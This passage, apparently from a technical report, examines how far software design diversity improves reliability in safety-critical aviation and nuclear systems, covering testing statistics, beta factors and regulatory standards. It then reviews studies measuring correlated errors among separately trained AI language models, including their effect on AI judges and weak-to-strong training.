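Versions in service have disagreed, but nobody can calculate how many failures diversity prevented without knowing the cause of each disagreement. In some cases one version may have been wrong and the others may have prevented a failure. A disagreement can also come from a temporary hardware fault, which identical copies would survive just as well, or from differences between correct versions, like those in the valve example. The manufacturers said they had found some software faults, none of them threatening.

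However, Knight and Leveson cite a report by Taylor that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had contained shared faults. The report, which dates from the 1980s or earlier, shows that such faults occur in working systems as well as in experiments with students, but it does not show how often they caused failures.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence about the benefit of diversity, because such failures should be very rare with or without it. The ATSB counted 28 million flight hours for the A330 and A340. A flight control system that failed catastrophically once in a billion hours would have a 97 per cent chance of completing that many hours without a catastrophe, and one that failed ten times as often would have a 76 per cent chance. A tenfold difference in safety would therefore probably not show up in the accident statistics.

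Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the A320 and the 777 that designers cannot rely on diversity to protect against shared software failures. They note that neither manufacturer made a specific claim about how well diversity works, and that the 777 had only limited software diversity. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that diversity failed. Airbus treated diversity as an addition to careful development, and Littlewood and colleagues expect such an addition to improve reliability, provided that the extra complexity does not cancel the gain. The Shuttle's delayed launch and the landing at Taipei show that this complexity can itself cause failures.

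## What reliability can be claimed for one particular diverse system

Years of accident-free service and averages over many possible programs are both weak evidence about the programs installed in one particular system. An engineer assessing that system therefore needs evidence about the system itself, and the amount needed grows quickly as the required reliability rises.

### Why an average does not certify a pair

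Suppose tests support a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 for each of the two versions in a 1-out-of-2 system. The probability that both fail on the same demand could be anything from zero, if their failure sets do not overlap, to 0.001, if the sets are identical. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.000001, but the figures alone give no reason to prefer that value to any other in the range. Both extremes have occurred in experiments. One of the 1986 programs failed on all 323 inputs that made another fail, while two of the Hong Kong programs never failed together.

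The buyer of a single system wants to know how likely its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is to exceed some limit. This depends on both the average pfd of the systems that could have been built and how widely their pfds vary. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the average pfd, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the buyer can now be 99 per cent sure that the system's pfd is no higher than 0.001, compared with 0.01 for a single version. This could happen if the better versions all failed on the same few demands, while the extra faults in the worse versions were scattered. A method could also improve the average pfd but make a given system less likely to meet its requirement. Nobody knows how widely pfds vary among the systems that a real development method could produce.

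Littlewood and colleagues also describe a rough bound for assessors. Suppose that fault i occurs in a version with probability pᵢ and causes failures on a fraction qᵢ of demands, and that faults occur independently and affect separate demands. The average pfd is Σ pᵢqᵢ for one version and Σ pᵢ²qᵢ for a pair, so

average pfd of the pair ≤ (largest pᵢ) × (average pfd of one version).

If no fault has more than a one in ten chance of occurring in a version, adding a second version reduces the average pfd at least tenfold. But assessors have to estimate that chance, and it can be high. In the 2026 repeat of the 1986 experiment, 18 of the 48 AI-written programs had the same fault, so the bound would have guaranteed a reduction by a factor of only 2.7. The bound also applies only to the average pfd, so a particular system could be worse.

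### What failure-free tests can show

Testing avoids these assumptions by measuring the system directly. If its pfd is q, the chance that it handles N independently drawn demands without a failure is (1 − q)ᴺ. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that the pfd is no worse than q, testers need enough demands to bring this chance down to 1 per cent:

(1 − q)ᴺ ≤ 0.01, so N ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − q), or about 4.6/q.

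| Pfd to be shown | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The 99 per cent figure means that a system with a pfd worse than 0.001 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all 4,603 demands. It is not the probability that a system which passed has a pfd of 0.001 or better, because that also depends on what the assessors had reason to believe before the test.

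The calculation requires test demands in the same proportions as in service, and an oracle that recognises every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, explain why reactor protection suits this kind of testing. Each simulated incident should end in a shutdown, so a failure is easy to recognise. The software normally resets after a shutdown, so testers can run the incidents without waiting months between them. If the software fails a test, its developers correct it and the testers start again from zero.

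Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computer-based primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code. It was originally required to have a pfd of 0.0001. Littlewood and colleagues report that a later analysis found the plant's risk would still be tolerable with a pfd of 0.001, and the regulator accepted that figure. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the final version of the software went through 5,000 simulated demands, enough to support 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence. The same tests would give only 39 per cent confidence in the original 0.0001.

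For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the developers proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and said they would look into running 50,000 on a simulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* kept to the regulator's expectation of 50,000. Walker (2024), in *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing*, describes tests by the power company EDF that supported a modest claim, a pfd better than 0.01. These tests cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of pandemic restrictions.

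Bishop and Povyakalo also worked out what testers can claim if they test the versions separately and assume nothing about independence. Suppose each of two versions passes 4,603 separately drawn demands. In the worst case, both versions would fail on exactly the same demands, so all 9,206 tests check for the same failures. The pair's pfd is then at most about 0.0005, with 99 per cent confidence. This is half the bound for a single version, whereas multiplying the two versions' bounds would give a figure 1,000 times smaller than the single-version bound. A 2-out-of-3 system with the same number of tests per version also gets 0.0005, because in the worst case two versions share all their failures and the third has none.

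### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for each critical system to cause less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this goal is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

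They also calculated how much testing it would take to show that a system meets the target. If assessors start with no information about a system's failure rate and then see it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so an even chance of a billion further hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate meets the target would take 4.6 billion hours. Even if all 28 million flight hours of the Airbus A330 and A340 had been failure-free operation of unchanged software, they would show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 160 failures per billion hours.

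In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider testing many copies of a system at once. If the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Testing faster than real time would help little, because a flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity for this. A reactor protection system, however, can be tested with demands that arrive much faster than they do in service.

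A developer can't avoid this testing by testing each version to a moderate level and multiplying the results, unless the versions are known to fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a vote among them would fail about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose instead that two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have a 92 per cent chance of showing no coincident failure, and the developer might conclude that the versions were independent. The system would then be failing more than 300 times as often as calculated.

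This difficulty applies to any voting system. A majority vote fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together, so every pair must fail together less often than the target rate. Measuring such a low rate directly takes as long as testing the whole system. A formula might predict it from quantities that are easier to measure, but checking the formula on systems that reliable would also take too long. Experiments on less reliable programs can show that a formula is wrong, but not that it still holds at one failure in a billion hours.

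A development method's good record is also too little evidence for the reliability required. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has met its target on all n previous projects, and assessors know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the next product misses the target. Combining this record with testing and diversity justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini find that the improvement is far smaller than needed.

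### The beta factor

Engineers who assess redundant hardware have a simple way to allow for common-cause failures. The beta factor, β, is the assumed share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner. For two identical components, each with a pfd of p,

pfd of the pair ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers failures with a shared cause and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 5 per cent, the first term is 0.00005 and the second about 0.0000009, so the pair fails on about 51 demands in a million. If the two failed independently, the pair would fail on one in a million. β determines almost the entire result, so assessors need a good reason for the value they choose.

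Engineers can estimate how often hardware components will fail together, because manufacturers make the same relay or valve in large numbers and operators record how many fail and how often several fail together. Engineers also know many of the shared causes, such as heat, vibration and faulty maintenance, and can reduce them. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent if the components have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated and well shielded. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and no such physical barrier stops two people from making the same mistake.

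The programming experiments show how much β would vary for design faults. In the 1986 experiment, an average pair of programs failed together on 13 cases in a million and an average program failed on 698, so β was about 2 per cent. For the AI-written programs of 2026, the average pair failed together on 57 cases in a million and the average program failed on 387, so β was about 15 per cent. For individual pairs, β ranged from zero to 100 per cent. A typical hardware value of a few per cent would have been about right for the average pair in 1986 but several times too low in 2026, and it would have been of very little use for estimating β for a particular pair.

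Assessors can seldom correct the figure afterwards. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that hardware models use records of many failures, whereas a successful test of safety software produces none. If neither version has failed, there are no data for calculating what share of their failures they have in common. A β for design faults can still be useful as a cautious allowance, but the assessor has to justify it for the particular pair.

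### Different measurements, similar difficulties

The case for independence is stronger for functionally diverse channels than for two programs that read the same inputs. One reactor channel might use temperature and another pressure, with different sensors, calculations and actuators. A broken temperature sensor does not affect the pressure channel, and a programmer's mistake about temperature may have no equivalent in the pressure program.

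Littlewood and colleagues show that the channels cannot be assumed independent just because they have no direct links, such as shared software modules. Every demand on the plant is a single physical event that both channels must handle, and an event that is hard to recognise from temperature may also be hard to recognise from pressure.

Suppose that nine incidents in ten are simple, and each channel has a 0.0001 probability of failing on them. The tenth is a complicated sequence of events, on which each channel's probability of failing is 0.01. Each channel then has an average failure probability of 0.00109. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on about 1.2 demands in a million. Instead, both fail on about ten in a million, although they share no sensor, code or programmer. Joint failures would be much rarer if the complicated incidents were hard for only one channel, but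 the assessor needs evidence of this.

Functional diversity remains a good way to make a system safer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation required the developers of the UK EPR to demonstrate it for frequent faults, and the work led to some changes in the protection system's design. But showing that each frequent fault has two different means of protection does not give the probability that both contain design faults.

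### A complex channel and a simple one that may be perfect

Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system that does not use computers. According to a government statement in Hansard (1989), the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the more likely ones. The secondary system is much simpler, so its designers could plausibly argue that it contains no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how such an argument can support a claim about the reliability of the two systems together.

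Let channel A be complex, with a pfd of pA. Let channel B be simple, with a probability pB of being imperfect. Perfect here means that B's design would never cause a dangerous failure, however long it ran. Littlewood and Rushby treat physical breakdowns separately. They prove that a 1-out-of-2 system made of A and B satisfies

pfd of the system ≤ pA × pB.

The system can fail only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The cautious assumption is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the system fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand, because B's imperfection does not depend on which demand arrives. Under this assumption, the probability that the system fails is pA multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

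The same step is invalid for two ordinary channels, because a failure of B on a particular demand suggests that the demand is hard. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking whether B has any fault at all. Their method therefore gives B no credit for the many demands it would handle correctly even if it had a fault.

Suppose tests support a pA of 0.001 and assessors put pB at 0.01. The bound is then 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Testing the whole system to this level would take about 460,000 failure-free demands, but testing A to 0.001 takes only 4,603. Most of the remaining work is justifying the claim that B has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect.

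Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and the assessors' beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose the assessors think there is an even chance that the engineers misunderstood the plant's safety requirements. If the engineers understood them, pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002. If not, pA is 0.0018 and pB is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000164, which is 64 per cent more than the product of the averages.

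Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common problem, such as a wrong requirement, makes both channels useless. They then assume that the remaining beliefs are independent:

pfd of the system ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

With C at 0.00001, the example gives about 0.00002, twice the original bound. The value of C comes partly from guidance for British nuclear plants, which recommends 0.00001 as the limit for claims about common-cause failure. C soon becomes the main obstacle to a lower bound. Reducing both pA and pB to 0.0001 would make their product one in a hundred million, but the total would still be about 0.00001.

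Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not require beliefs about pA and pB to be independent. If assessors are 95 per cent confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 0.0001, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below one in a hundred million. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up because, at worst, the two claims are never wrong at the same time. The method doesn't limit the pfd in the remaining 15 per cent of cases, so it doesn't give an average pfd.

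The argument depends on good evidence that B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple channel that has been extensively analysed, ideally with a computer-checked proof. If testing or analysis finds a fault in B after development, the claim of perfection is false and the developers must replace the channel. Littlewood and Strigini were more sceptical in 1993. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where proofs had yet done so.

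AI has since made such proofs far easier to produce, which could make the possibly perfect channel practical in many more systems. But each proof covers only the properties that someone has written down, so a program proved free of memory errors can still fail to shut down a reactor.

If a requirement is wrong, a proof that a system meets it can mislead, just as a test can. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recount that the computer controlling fuel transfer gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was required to ignore its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. A proof that the warning computer met this requirement would not have revealed that the requirement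 was wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend checking a simple monitor against the safety needs of the whole aircraft, such as enough fuel in each tank, rather than against the detailed requirements of its components.

### How standards and regulators treat diversity

Aviation guidance gives no fixed numerical credit for diverse software. Littlewood and colleagues report that under the 1992 edition, a company could propose diversity in place of some standard assurance work if it demonstrated the specific benefit. The current edition, DO-178C (2011), is similar. It usually treats multiple versions as additional protection after each has met the normal verification objectives. Developers may do less verification on each version if the aircraft's safety assessment shows that the resulting risk of losing a function is acceptable.

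DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting that benefit from development records because, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, existing methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". Aviation regulators rely mainly on the rigour of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini note that the target of one failure in a billion hours formally excludes software faults.

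IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and each step up corresponds to a tenfold lower probability of failure. Its 2010 edition recommends diverse software written to the same specification only at the highest level, and it rates functionally diverse software more highly. A designer who combines two sufficiently independent elements can claim at most one level more protection against design faults than either has alone. That is far less than the thousandfold gain from multiplying two pfds of 0.001. The standard's method for estimating β applies to hardware-related common-cause failures.

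British nuclear regulators also expect evidence for the particular design. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asked Westinghouse for more evidence that the secondary protection system of its AP1000 reactor was diverse. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, say that, in general, a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) can present diversity as a useful defence but cannot quantify the improvement. They propose planting faults in two finished programs to estimate how much their failures overlap. The estimate would depend on whether the planted faults resemble the real ones.

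The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes that a digital protection system might suffer a common-cause failure, and requires the applicant to analyse the consequences. Under its 1993 policy, if such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing either that function or another that gave adequate protection. The Commission expanded the policy in 2023 to let applicants use estimates of risk. An applicant may now show that a particular common-cause failure contributes little to the plant's risk, or that measures other than diversity prevent it or limit its effects. If the failure matters to the plant's risk and those measures are not adequate, the applicant must still provide a diverse means of protection. This can be manual action by an operator, if there is enough time and the same failure is unlikely to disable the manual controls.

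## Measurements of errors that separately trained AI models share

Eckhardt and Lee's theory applies to any process that produces versions, given a set of demands that each version gets right or wrong. Training an AI model is such a process, so the theory also covers models that check or outvote one another. The theory is easier to test on models than on programs, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same thousands of questions. Pairs of models are wrong together, and give the same wrong answer, much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers can measure this overlap well but know much less about its causes.

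### From programming teams to training runs

A training run corresponds to a programming team, a trained model to a program version, and a question to a demand. The difficulty θ(x) becomes the proportion of all models developers might have trained that would answer question x wrongly. Two models drawn at random are then both wrong with probability (E[θ])² + Var(θ), as for programs.

This result still holds when models are trained on the same data. If a false claim appears on many of the web pages that every developer uses, θ(x) is high for questions about it, as it would be for programmers who all learned an error from the same textbook. The result no longer holds when developers train one model on text that another wrote, which they often do. This is like giving one team's code to the other. The two models' failures are then dependent even on a fixed question, so the probability that both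 fail on it is no longer θ(x)².

The assumption of random drawing also fits AI models poorly. Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, and many smaller developers adapt a model that a larger one has released, so a leaderboard contains groups of related models. A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so θ(x) has to average over repeated answers as well as over models. Test designers choose the questions, so an error rate on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is not a probability of failure in use.

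### Both wrong, and both giving the same wrong answer

As with programs, comparing two models' answers exposes a coincident failure only if the wrong answers differ. Some studies count all coincident failures and others count only identical wrong answers, so their figures are easy to confuse.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates how often two models fail together from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Of the questions that at least one of the two gets wrong, J is the share that both get wrong. E is the share of these joint failures in which the two wrong answers match. Among questions that at least one model gets wrong, J × E is the share on which both give the same wrong answer.

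J and E have different chance rates. If two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ fail independently, both are wrong on p₁p₂ of all questions, and

chance rate for J = p₁p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

For E, suppose a question has k options, of which k − 1 are wrong and equally likely to be chosen. When both models are wrong, they pick the same wrong option with probability 1/(k − 1), which is one in three with four options and one in nine with ten. A true-or-false question has only one wrong option, so two models that both get it wrong always give the same answer.

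For example, two independent models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of four-option questions would both be wrong on 4 per cent of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 per cent. J would be 11 per cent.

Wrong options are seldom equally tempting, however. If a wrong answer falls on option a with probability qₐ, two models that choose independently match with probability

Σ qₐ² = 1/(k − 1) + (k − 1) × Var(q).

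This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument applied to answer options instead of demands. If wrong answers are split 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three options, two models that both answer wrongly will match 54 per cent of the time, even if neither has influenced the other. An even split would give 33 per cent. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, Tieman and Markou found that two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as 1/(k − 1), the rate for an even split. They therefore estimate the chance rate for each pair from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question match. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

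A raw count of shared errors means little without the rate expected by chance, but we can calculate how often the models would have to be wrong to produce that count by chance. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports an average J of 52 per cent between language models on one document-classification task. Independent models would reach that figure only if each misclassified 68 per cent of the documents. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), models from four developers all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. Four independent models with equal error rates would do so only if each were wrong 49 per cent of the time, about as often as if they were guessing.

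### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors in three datasets. Two came from leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University. The researchers generated the third by having models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

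| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Material | 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | 14,042 questions with four options | 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job |
| Measure | Same answer when both are wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Correlation between rating errors |
| Average | 42% | 60% | About 0.65 |
| Chance rate | 13% | 33% | 0, if the human ratings are exact |

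Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. People often quote the well-known figure of 60 per cent without its chance rate, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* does. The figure is a value of E and does not measure how often both models are wrong, but it is easy to misread as the share of errors that two models have in common.

Other averages from the same data give a rough estimate of how often HELM pairs failed together. The typical pair gave the same wrong answer on 24 per cent of the questions that at least one of the two got wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that this happened on 9.2 per cent of all questions. These averages imply that both models were wrong on about 15 per cent of questions and at least one was wrong on about 38 per cent, which gives an average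 error rate of about 27 per cent. Independent models with that error rate would both be wrong on only 7 per cent of questions, so HELM pairs failed together about twice as often as independence predicts. When both models were wrong, their answers matched almost twice as often as they would if each wrong option were equally likely to be chosen.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most when both were wrong. A shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared architecture (the design of the model's network) raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, the regression predicts 74 per cent agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with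 60 per cent for an average pair. The same increase in accuracy adds only 5 points on Hugging Face, so accuracy has a larger effect than a shared developer only on HELM.

This trend could appear even if better models do not work more alike. Accurate models get the easy questions right and may fail mainly on questions where one wrong option is nearly correct. They would then choose the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equivalent.

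Some pairs of models were practically duplicates. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. These made up about 22 per cent of all questions. Since Palmyra's accuracy was 78 per cent, practically every question it got wrong was one that Google's model also got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the models are related, so a buyer who wanted two independent models might well have chosen this pair.

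### Résumés and simulated hiring

For the résumé task, Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The correlation of 0.65 comes partly from this definition, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, two models that erred independently would still show a correlation of 0.5.

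The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Every employer may have been right to reject some of these applicants.

The results changed when each employer had one post to fill and applicants could choose between offers. If all employers used the same model, they hired fewer of the best applicants. But the same applicants received several offers, so the people hired were more likely to get a job they preferred. Employers did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

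### Models that judge or train other models

Researchers had earlier asked similar questions about programs that classify images. In 2020 Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced a measure called error consistency to compare such programs with one another and with people. It takes the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong and corrects it for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

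Two independent classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of images would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of them. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, their error consistency is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of images instead of the expected 1 per cent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted this measure to language models. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model is. Their version keeps the formula but defines observed agreement as the probability that both models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option,

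chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1).

A score of zero means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The chance term assumes that all questions are equally hard and that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so a positive score can result from variation in the questions and options as well as from similarity between the models.

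Goel and colleagues used the measure to study AI judges. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked the answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between mark and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

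Kim and colleagues found a similar bias with multiple-choice questions, where the arithmetic is simple. The judge accepts an answer if it matches the judge's own, so

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, including 5 per cent that the judge gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on another 12 per cent. The judge would then score the model's accuracy at 77 per cent (70 − 5 + 12). In the leaderboard data, judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

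Shared errors also limit how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from the answers of a smaller one, its teacher. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1 per cent accuracy, 4.1 points below their teachers, and gained 7.4 points on average. They tended to gain less on tasks where they already resembled their teachers more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after adjustment for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

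Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. This matches the trend on HELM, and part of the reason could again be that some wrong options attract more answers than others.

### How much of the overlap is correlation

Two models can share many errors because their errors are correlated, or simply because both are often wrong. Gorbett and colleagues separate these contributions. They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and defined false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

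false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the false agreement expected if the models were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models accept 20 per cent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, false agreement is 9.8 per cent. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2 per cent, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

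Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five sets of claims. They took each model's verdict both from its output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. When both methods were set to accept the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3 per cent for outputs and 9.1 per cent for one type of probe. Nearly all of this reduction came from higher accuracy: the independent term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent.

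Choosing models from different families helped very little. With that type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, partly because two families contributed only one model each and these models were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement was 8.4 per cent both within and across families. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so measuring a pair is far more informative than knowing its models' families.

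All these figures require an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to calculate a minimum rate of false agreement without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check gave minimums of 2 to 11 per cent. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as agreement on the truth. Training models to be consistent would therefore make the check less useful without necessarily reducing their shared errors.

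### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The formula for false agreement shows how much correlation matters but doesn't explain its cause. Wrong answer keys may be one cause. Suppose 2 per cent of the keys are wrong, every model is marked wrong on those questions, and the models otherwise err independently. Two models that each really err on 30 per cent of questions would appear to fail together 1.1 times as often as independence predicts. For two models that each err on 5 per cent, the factor would be 4.7. A few wrong keys could therefore make errors seem more correlated as models improve.

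Two studies suggest that mistakes in answer keys are not the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the shared error by only 5.3 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 on simple, carefully checked statements, where the key has almost no mistakes. Mistakes in the key could still have a larger effect among the most accurate models on the leaderboards, which make few errors of their own.

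Chance can make errors correlate, as a bad answer key can. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But when an unlikely event happens, all the forecasters who correctly thought it unlikely err in the same direction. Two forecasters who both correctly gave each of many events a 30 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on each event.

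Models may also share errors because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so how much they disagreed indicated how hard each item was for people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, the correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains only a small part of the overlap.

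That does not rule out difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, which depends on how many models fail on a question, because models can all fail on a question that people find easy. On the 51 questions that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although this was the right answer to only a sixth of all questions. The models seem to apply this label too broadly, and they may well have learned to do so from similar training data. If so, shared training and question difficulty are compatible explanations, because the training makes these questions hard for the models.

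Comparing pairs of models gives clearer evidence, because a hard question, a tempting option or a wrong answer key affects every model tested on it. If some pairs share more errors than others of similar accuracy, those pairs probably have something else in common. Kim and colleagues found this pattern for models with the same developer or architecture, and Gorbett and colleagues found it for models from the same family. Tieman and Markou measured how much structure two models' writing had in common by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

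These differences between pairs explain only part of the overlap. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the error correlation between models from different families was roughly 70 per cent of that within families. The study of numerical estimates did not detect an effect of family. It found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models, so separate training removes some shared errors but leaves many.

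The evidence on architecture is weak. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of other developers' models, so two models with the same architecture may also have had much of the same training. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon models, one a transformer, the usual design for language models, and the other based on a different design called Mamba. They concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. However, their figures for the versions trained to follow instructions suggest that architecture may have some effect. The Falcon transformer had similarity scores of 0.17 with a Llama transformer and 0.16 with a Mistral one, while the Mamba model scored only 0.07 and 0.06 with the same two models. But the two Falcon models may also have had different training data, and one comparison is not enough to establish whether architecture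 matters.

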